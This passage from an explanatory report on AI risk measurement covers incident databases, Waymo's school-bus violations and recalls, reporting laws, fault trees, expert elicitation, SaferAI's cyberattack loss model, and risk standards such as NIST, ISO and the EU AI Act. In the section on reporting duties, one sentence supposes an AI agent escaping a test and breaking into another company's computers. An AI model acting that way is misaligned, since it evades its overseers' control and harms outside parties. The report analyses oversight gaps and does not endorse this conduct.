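| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Companies that make or run automated vehicles | Crashes with automated driving in use | Dangerous driving without a crash is left out |
| US medical device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals must report; doctors and patients may | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Staff may not suspect the device |

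Incident databases can count the same event differently. The AI Incident Database groups cases with the same system, cause and harm as "variants" of the first, so 20 Waymo cars passing 20 school buses might add only one incident to the total. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025) labels Waymo's school bus violations an incident on the grounds that they are "realized safety risks", although the underlying article reported no accident. A risk analyst would call a car passing a stopped school bus a hazard, and would count harm only if the car hit someone.

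Crashes are easier to define, but the official data still contain duplicates. Jang started with 3,773 reports filed under NHTSA's order, of which 437 were older versions of other reports. After removing crashes in car parks and those without automated driving in use, he found another 363 reports of crashes already in the data, often because two companies, such as Cruise and its owner General Motors, had reported the same crash.

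Medical device reports have a different weakness, which is that software errors can go unrecognised. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and a year later the case looks like a fast-growing cancer or a human mistake, so nobody has an obvious reason to report the software. The US Food and Drug Administration, which collects the reports, warns that they can't be used to establish how often an event occurs.

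### More reports or more driving

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share of events reported

If reports of driverless crashes double, the cars may have driven twice as far, crashed twice as often per mile, or attracted twice as much press attention, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to separate them with methods that health agencies use to track epidemics from incomplete case reports. They chose driverless cars because they could check the AI Incident Database against records from California, which requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four driverless incidents a month, while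 the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12). The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

They then divided the database's incidents by California's mileage for the four years from December 2020. The monthly number of incidents was almost flat, falling by 0.007 each month, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the incidents that people see. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because a rate trend at least this steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate had not changed. The paper's main text doesn't include this probability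 for the count. The example is a good reason to ask for mileage, but it doesn't establish that driverless cars became safer.

For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to mileage. In a second case study, on deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of people who had bookmarked eight software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After adjusting for this number, they dated the rise in risk to March 2022, about a year before reported incidents surged. But bookmarks measure programmers' interest, and a fraudster can make thousands of fake videos with one copy of a program. The date therefore depends on a guess about use that nobody can check.

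Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts make the final judgement, using the counts as one input. They show that a reader of the database can pick out Cruise's arrival in California and later withdrawal. But they already knew this history, so the exercise is a poor test of what experts could learn about an unfamiliar technology.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang studied what kinds of crashes driverless cars have rather than how many, so he did not need mileage data and could include every company that files under NHTSA's order. He compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he counted as serious enough to report. For single-vehicle crashes,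 the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

A type of crash can make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes even when the fleet has more crashes of that type. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 10 of them while turning, and a driverless fleet has 400, 12 of them while turning. Turning crashes make up 10% of the human drivers' total and 3% of the fleet's, although the fleet has more crashes both while turning and otherwise.

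Rear-end crashes allow a stronger conclusion, because each one has a striking vehicle and a struck vehicle. If a fleet's chance of being struck from behind depends mainly on how much it drives, the number of times this happens can stand in for mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The IIHS study of Waymo, which did use mileage, implies a similar figure of about 15, although it covers many of the same crashes. The method would make a car that brakes abruptly look safer than it is, because such a car gets hit more often, but Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving before impact.

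Filing habits can also create differences that do not exist on the road. Operators often tow a driverless car that can't continue on its own, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Reversing accidents appeared to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human-driven ones when he treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash, but none remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

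### Why the cars passed the buses

After the Atlanta case, most of the evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024. By 20 November 2025, the district had documented 19 Waymo violations since the start of the school year, and it asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall.

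Waymo filed a recall report with NHTSA on 10 December. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account and covers 3,067 vehicles. A recall of this kind is carried out by updating software, so it doesn't take cars off the road. Waymo owns the whole fleet and had finished installing the new software by 17 November, more than three weeks before it filed.

The account shows how a case can reveal causes. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Each feature was reasonable, but the combination was dangerous in a way that would be hard to foresee by testing either one alone.

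This explanation probably doesn't cover every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the Austin district had counted. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and the August release can't have caused the earliest of them.

A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. If the car was relying on the assistant's wrong answer, the November software could not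 have prevented this pass. Testing the driving software without its remote assistants would have missed the problem.

### Whether the fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

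"Most" is hard to interpret without the total and the dates. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, while up to 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If, hypothetically, NHTSA knew of 25 incidents before the fix and 35 after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell from 2.8 to 1.0. Waymo's fleet may also have driven more in the second period, and schools were watching more closely, both of which would make the fix look less effective than it was.

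Austin's school district counted 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to its November letter. It counted five more in roughly the next five school weeks, bringing the total to 24 by mid-January, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to 1, which could easily be due to chance. The fix didn't end the violations, and some of the later ones came after Waymo had spent four hours testing two of its cars with seven of the district's buses.

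If Waymo's statement about citations is complete, something did improve later. If violations had continued at one a week, about 20 school weeks without any would be almost impossible by chance, provided the cameras were still running and the cars were still driving at school times. But a later update or better-trained assistants could have caused the improvement, and the query concerns the November 2025 remedy. Police also don't issue a citation for every incident that a regulator might count.

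### Recalls that limit where the cars go

Waymo's next recall followed a single reported event. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Because of a fault, a car might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps the same day, while a permanent remedy was in development. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

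In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on motorways and continue at speed. The company had already restricted motorway driving. It began installing new software on 16 June and, according to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, began returning to motorways on 25 June.

The school bus remedy aimed to improve the cars' behaviour, while these temporary measures reduced their exposure to the hazard. Reducing exposure is quick and doesn't require engineers to understand the fault, but a period without incidents then provides little evidence about the software. Waymo cars that stay off motorways can't enter motorway construction zones, however bad their software is. Evidence on the June remedy therefore starts with the cars' return to motorways, and interpreting incident counts requires knowing how many construction zones they have encountered since.

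### A low crash rate and a repeated failure

When reporters asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its record of far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both the record and the complaint about the buses can be accurate, because an overall crash rate averages over all miles driven, and very few of those miles are near stopped school buses.

Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that on those miles Waymo's cars injure people at ten times the average human rate of 3.77 crashes per million miles. Everywhere else they keep to Waymo's published rate of 0.67. The overall rate is then

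0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 37.7 = 0.674

Nobody could detect the difference between 0.670 and 0.674, even though the cars in this example would be very dangerous to schoolchildren. In reality, the known bus violations caused no crashes, so they did not change the rate.

A repeated failure does not prove that self-driving cars are worse than human drivers. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, an assistant chief of the school district's police points out that about 98% of drivers who were cited once were not cited again, while Waymo received 24 citations. But Waymo is the registered owner of a fleet, which would collect several citations even if each car behaved like an average driver. The 24 were also a small part of the more than 7,000 citations issued to all vehicles. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with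 a stopped bus. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of these encounters a week across the country, but that figure is too vague to calculate a rate, and the comparison would also need a count of human drivers' encounters.

The assistant chief did identify a real difference, though. A fine may teach one driver to stop, but it has no effect on the others. A software fault affects every car running that software until the company finds the cause, and a good fix then reaches all of them within days. Repeated failures after a fix are therefore more worrying in a fleet than the same number spread among unrelated drivers.

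Companies can also respond to an incident with a comparison that leaves out the main question. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Blad notes that NHTSA is also examining how the cars behave around schools, including their speed. Because Waymo's comparison starts with a human driver in "this same situation," it can't show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

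### Duties to report, and what still goes missing

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened, and five days later NHTSA received the report its order requires. The agency learned of the first school bus case from the press because the order covers crashes but not near misses.

Newer laws extend reporting duties to other AI systems. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California gives developers of such models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

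The definition of a reportable incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadline. California's list includes loss of control of a model, but only if it kills or injures someone. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers might not qualify under that heading. The rules also require companies to report incidents but not how much their systems are used, so a regulator would still need something like California's mileage reports to calculate an incident rate.

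Even a mandatory report can be incomplete. Jang compared the boxes that companies ticked in their crash reports with the descriptions they wrote. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in a box, at least 237 (46%) did not mention the police in the description. Descriptions also left out the airbag deployment in at least 18% of the reports that recorded one, and the injury in 7.5% of those that recorded one. Someone who read only the descriptions would have thought many of these crashes were minor.

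## Expert estimates and risk models

Waymo could trace its school bus violations to a fault because the violations had already happened. Harms that have never happened leave no records, and very rare ones leave too few to estimate how often they occur. Analysts therefore divide the path to such a harm into steps, estimate a probability for each step and combine the estimates in a risk model. Nuclear engineers have used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, since the 1970s.

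### Failure modes, one part at a time

Suppose a pharmacy offers a chatbot that tells parents how much liquid paracetamol to give a child. The chatbot asks for the child's weight, looks up the dose in a drug database and drafts an answer. A second program checks the draft, and a pharmacist approves it before the parent sees it.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it could fail and what would follow. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For the pharmacy, with invented scores, part of the list might be:

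| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot reads pounds as kilograms | Child gets more than twice the right dose | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Database lists the wrong strength for a syrup | Every child who takes that syrup gets a wrong dose | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Checking program crashes | Parent waits longer for an answer | 2 | 6 | 1 | 12 |

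The product is only a rough guide. A minor failure with a severity of 3 and a frequency of 9 could also reach 108, though few pharmacists would consider it as urgent as an overdose. FMEA also assumes that harm begins when a part fails, and engineers normally consider failures one at a time, so they can easily miss harm that requires two at once.

### A short fault tree

Engineers can draw a fault tree to study how failures combine. They start with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and work backwards to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must occur, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. A wrong dose reaches a parent only if either the chatbot misreads the weight or the database is wrong, and both the checking program and the pharmacist then miss the error.

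Suppose the chatbot misreads the weight in 2 of every 1,000 questions and the database gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000. The checking program misses 5% of wrong doses, and the pharmacist misses 10% of the rest that get through. If all these failures are independent, the probability of the top event is

(0.002 + 0.001) × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000015

or 15 wrong doses per million questions. (Strictly, an OR gate also requires subtracting the chance that both failures occur together, but here that is only 2 in a million.)

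Now suppose the checking program looks up doses in the same database as the chatbot. It still catches 95% of the misread weights, but it approves every dose that is wrong because of the database. If the pharmacist relies on that database too, nobody catches these errors.

| Who uses the chatbot's database | Wrong doses from misread weights, per million | Wrong doses from database errors, per million | Total |
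|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the checking program nor the pharmacist | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| The checking program only | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Both | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The shared database makes the risk 67 times as high, and an engineer who tested the safeguards only on misread weights would not notice. Listing the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event, can reveal such problems. A database error is enough by itself when everything uses one source, whereas every combination contains three failures when the sources are separate.

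Shared causes are likely in AI systems, for example when a developer uses the same language model to write answers and to check them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with 22 experts, finds that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent and that this is rarely justified. Modeling the connections takes much more work as inputs are added, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45.

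A fault tree also contains only the failures its authors thought of. Jackson and colleagues consider this a serious limitation for general-purpose AI.

### When every part works

A child can get an overdose even if nothing in the pharmacy's system fails. Suppose a parent asks about paracetamol syrup in the morning and a cold remedy in the afternoon. Each answer gives the correct dose and passes both the checking program and the pharmacist's review, but both products contain paracetamol, so the child takes twice the safe amount.

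Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents like this. Its users assume that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken. They begin with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives. Then they examine each control action, such as recommending a dose, for conditions in which it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

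For the pharmacy chatbot, analysts would find that recommending a correct dose is dangerous if the child has already taken paracetamol. They would then look for reasons the chatbot might do this, and find that it never asks about other medicines. Waymo's school bus fault was similar, since it came from a conflict between two features that were each reasonable.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so a team that finds 50 dangerous conditions needs another way to decide which matter most. The pharmacy could measure most of its probabilities by testing the system or reading its records. For a harm nobody has seen, analysts usually have to ask experts to estimate the probability.

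### Asking experts for numbers

Expert elicitation is a structured way of turning experts' judgements into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of it as a precedent for using it with AI. Many versions derive from the Delphi method. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives that method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

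In a common method called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first works alone, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator then helps them compare answers and reasons. The discussion often reveals that two experts understood the question differently. Afterwards, each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the results.

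The method of combining expert estimates can matter a great deal. If three experts estimate a probability at 1%, 2% and 40%, the median is 2%, the geometric mean is 4.3% and the ordinary average is 14.3%. The median is unaffected by how far the third estimate is from the others, while the average depends mostly on that estimate.

Organisers can also test experts on questions with known answers. If an expert gives 20 ranges, each with 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the right answer, so an expert who gets only 10 is badly overconfident. Organisers can then give more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and reasonably narrow, since anyone can be right by giving enormous ranges. This works only if skill on the known questions carries over to the unknown ones, which is hard to establish for AI systems that don't exist yet.

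### A model of losses from cyberattacks

The most detailed published example of this approach for AI misuse is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI. The paper models nine attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that steal secrets.

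In the scenario they describe most fully, small criminal groups lock the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. The model of annual losses has four factors:

expected loss = groups × attempts per group × P(success) × damage per success

Without AI, the most likely values give

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

The 6.4% is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of an attack, from getting into the network to locking the files, since the attackers must succeed at all of them. Each probability assumes success at the previous step, so the steps need not be independent.

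Murray and colleagues took these baseline figures from police reports, government agencies and security companies. The sources often disagree. One company put the average ransom payment at about $0.55 million and another at about $2.73 million, although they covered different periods and victims. The number of groups is even less certain, ranging from 1 to 40. If the other factors stay the same, that range gives an annual loss of anywhere from about $10 million to $410 million.

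### From benchmark scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five levels from each benchmark. They then asked experts how likely the attackers would be to succeed at a given step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given level. The experts answered similar questions about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage.

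Benchmark tasks were sometimes only weakly related to the steps of a real attack. For example, neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the experts had to use the AI's performance on Cybench's code-breaking exercises to guess whether a victim would pay an extortionist.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave two rounds of estimates. Between rounds, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, ran a discussion. Each expert had up to 50 values to estimate, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of the project, puts one scenario at $10,000 and eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model that answered as five invented experts, and one human expert reviewed the results.

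They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The result was a range of possible annual losses.

Drawing all four factors from one expert at a time keeps each person's optimism or pessimism consistent across them. Suppose one expert thinks AI would double each factor, and another thinks it would change none. Drawing from one expert at a time gives a 16-fold increase half the time and no change otherwise, for an average multiplier of 8.5. Choosing an expert at random for each factor would give an average of about 5, and a 16-fold increase only once in 16 draws. However, the simulation still treats the uncertainties within one expert's answers as independent.

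### What drives the estimates

With the AI models of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by states, they fell. This seems odd, since attackers can simply choose not to use AI. The language model's explanations suggested that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but Murray and colleagues also give a statistical reason, which follows from a formula they used for quantities such as the number of groups:

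mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate ranges from 1 to 40 groups, with 10 the most likely number. The mean is 13.5. If the language model's estimate has the same most likely number but ranges from 5 to 15, the mean is 10. The number of groups appears to fall by 26% because the second range is narrower and more symmetrical. The language model often produced ranges like this, so the apparent falls are weak evidence that AI would reduce losses.

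Across the nine scenarios, the largest change came variously from the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage, but never from the number of attempts per attacker. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty about the total. In the scenario that human experts estimated, losses depended more on BountyBench than on Cybench. BountyBench's tasks may be more realistic, or the five levels chosen from it may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

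The choice of estimator mattered more than any of this. In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. When these estimates are multiplied together, the experts' figure for the increase in total losses could be more than ten times the model's. If the experts are closer to the truth, most of the published results may therefore be too low. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of language models.

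Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions raise the estimates. However, their nine scenarios leave out many kinds of attack, including any that AI makes possible for the first time. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### Asking for the total instead

A commenter on SaferAI's account argued that experts would give better answers if researchers asked them directly about the total damage, because the experts could then allow for effects the model leaves out, such as more criminals joining in when an attack pays well or companies spending more on defence when losses rise. The commenter also pointed out that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree with the model, and that the model's result doesn't show this disagreement.

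SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer and that a few older studies support using them. It conceded that multiplying the answers might cancel any gain in accuracy, and it had not compared the two approaches. Its strongest argument is that a total estimate cannot show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know when it chooses safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both expert estimates and risk modelling in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied programs that spread between computers and destroy data, such as NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed between 17 and 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in each round. Respondents considered a scenario in which freely available AI enables a quarter of moderately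 skilled hackers to write the rare, powerful attack code that such programs need.

Under their risk model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The median respondent's direct estimate of total annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The figures are not directly comparable, because the model's covers only the first major attack and the direct estimate covers all attacks. The two methods were also not independent, since respondents had read an early version of the report before answering.

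### How accurate experts have been

Halstead and Righetti found broad agreement on the size of the risk but much less on its causes, including whether states would launch such attacks and what moderately skilled hackers can do. Two people can reach similar totals even if one assumes many weak attackers and the other a few strong ones, so agreement on a total is not strong evidence that the total is right.

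The experts in Murray and colleagues' study also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI in the question became more capable. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.80, so some experts were much better than others at recognising that they might be wrong. However, this check compares experts with one another rather than with the truth. One expert also estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, which suggests a mistake.

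Some forecasts of AI capability can already be compared with events. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the capability level in the survey's scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed after the survey. They do not yet count the forecasts as wrong because nobody had publicly released a version of the model without strong safeguards, and they had not examined its abilities in depth.

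The Forecasting Research Institute has also found that experts tend to underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. This is a good reason to prepare for capabilities to arrive earlier than the median forecast. It does not show that experts underestimate harm, because an expert could underestimate test scores but overestimate the harm criminals would do with the same abilities. Researchers can easily check benchmark forecasts once the scores appear, but they cannot observe what ransom attacks would have cost without AI.

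### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics of quantitative models object that multiplying guesses gives false precision. Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that adding detail is worthwhile when data are poor, because a complicated model may look accurate even though its result depends on a few poorly supported assumptions. SaferAI has not yet validated its models against real incidents, and no one can do so for catastrophes that have never happened.

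The usual defense of numerical risk estimates is that a verbal rating contains the same guesses but hides them. Two reviewers may both call a risk "high" when one expects 100 attacks a year that cost $1 million each and the other expects one attack a century that costs $10 billion. They should want different safeguards, and writing down their numbers would reveal the disagreement. But both risks have an expected loss of $100 million a year, so publishing only that total would still hide it. The argument therefore supports publishing every factor and its range.

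SaferAI supports its case with the history of nuclear power. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents, which drew so much criticism that the commission partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from apparently minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such events. The commission later set a benchmark of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation, or less than one a century for 100 reactors.

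The comparison with nuclear engineering is encouraging, but it makes AI risk models look more reliable than they are. Nuclear engineers could collect failure records for pumps and valves, which do not change their behaviour to defeat safeguards. Estimates of AI misuse are based on far less data and concern people who adapt.

A rough model can still help with some decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that models with very different totals may agree on which safeguard is best. In Murray and colleagues' formula, halving the number of criminal groups halves the loss, whether the loss is $10 million or $410 million. But a regulator could not rely on the same formula to determine whether losses would stay below $100 million. Even the comparison of safeguards assumes that attackers don't respond. If a filter halved their success rate and they then made twice as many attempts, expected losses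 would not fall.

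## Risk management standards and product rules

After a risk has been estimated, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. For ordinary products, companies look for guidance in laws and in standards, which are mostly voluntary. Nearly all of these require a company to follow certain steps and keep records, but let the company decide how much risk is too much. New York City's law on hiring software is a useful test of this approach, because employers have had to publish the required measurements since July 2023.

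### A hiring tool under NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A retailer could apply them to software it buys to score job applications and invite the highest scorers to an interview.

The retailer governs the risk by deciding who is responsible for it. It gives one manager the authority to switch the software off, and its contract requires the vendor to supply data for testing. The retailer maps the risk by writing down what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. For example, the software might turn away good applicants who took a career break, or favour one sex. The retailer also records how its recruiters use the scores, because rejecting people automatically based on a score is riskier than having a recruiter read the score alongside the application.

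The retailer then chooses measurements for the harms it has listed, starting with the most serious. It could compare the selection rates of men and women, count how often recruiters overrule the software, and check whether high scorers do better in the job. The last check is difficult because the retailer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. NIST expects organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, so the retailer should record this gap. To manage the risk, it uses the results to decide whether to keep or abandon the software, change the cut-off score, or send borderline cases to a person. It repeats the measurements as the software and the applicants change.

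NIST deliberately set no limit on acceptable risk in its AI Risk Management Framework. If a retailer's hiring system selected women for interviews at 70% of the rate for men, the retailer could work through the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and still decide to keep using the system, although this might break discrimination law. The retailer's records would at least show the 70% figure and who accepted it, but no outside body checks those records unless a customer, regulator or court asks.

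### Certificates and guidance from ISO

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A company that follows it must assess its risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, choose safeguards, monitor the results and audit itself. It can then hire an accredited auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI, not whether any product is safe. For the hiring software, the auditor would check that the retailer has a method for assessing bias and follows it, but would not have to test the software.

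ISO/IEC 23894 is a guide to risk assessment, and organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO's general risk management standard, which focuses on an organisation's own objectives. A retailer that followed it literally could therefore rank a lawsuit above the harm to rejected applicants who never sue. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects for this. Under both standards, the company chooses its own measurements and limits.

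### What a risk matrix loses

Companies can also choose how to rank their risks, and many use a risk matrix. They give each risk a level from 1 to 5 for probability and another for severity, then multiply the two levels. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible loss, and each level covers an equal fifth of the scale.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Levels | Matrix score | Expected loss |
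|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and moderate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 0.152 |
| Rare and severe | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 0.010 |

The matrix ranks the rare risk higher, although the common one has about 15 times the expected loss. A company may have good reasons to give disasters extra weight, but the matrix doesn't do so consistently. A disaster with a probability of 0.001 and one with a probability of 0.19 both get a 5, though the second is 190 times as likely. For serious harms from AI, that difference is usually what the company most needs to know.

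Levels that each cover a tenfold range work better. The company should then add the levels instead of multiplying them, because adding exponents of ten is the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. If one risk's total is at least two higher than another's, its expected loss must also be higher. Risks with the same total can still differ in expected loss by a factor of nearly 100.

A risk matrix is a reasonable way to start a conversation because it is quick to fill in and gets engineers, lawyers and managers to discuss the same list of risks. But a team that can choose a cell can usually write down rough ranges for probability and severity instead.

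### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, along with AI used in areas such as education, credit and medical devices. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

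A provider of a high-risk system will have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine its data for bias, and test the system against metrics and limits that it has set in advance. The provider can choose lenient limits. It will also have to state the system's accuracy in the instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and monitor the system after sale. Employers that use these systems will have duties too, including oversight by trained staff. Providers of hiring software check their own compliance, while many medical devices need approval from an outside body. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

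Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them in 2023, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. They released their draft on quality management for public comment only that October. The delay was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption.

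### Medical devices and driverless cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks most AI medical devices before sale. Many makers only have to show that a new device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, often by testing it on stored scans. Makers of novel or riskier devices usually need more evidence. In the trial of IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, the maker set goals of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and 82.5% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. Goals like these apply to one product and one use, so they can reflect the harm a missed case would do to the patient.

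The FDA also lets makers seek approval for updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. Such a plan could cover an update to software that reads mammograms, for example, but the evidence for each new version would then come from the maker's own tests.

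No US federal agency has to approve a driverless car in this way. Under UL 4600, a voluntary standard for driverless vehicles, the developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, and an independent assessor reviews it. The developer must choose indicators that would show if part of its argument were wrong, though the standard doesn't specify a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. For example, a developer that claims its cars stop for school buses could count violations per thousand encounters. This count could have alerted Waymo to its school bus fault even without a crash.

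| Framework | Purpose | Evidence required | Who checks | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
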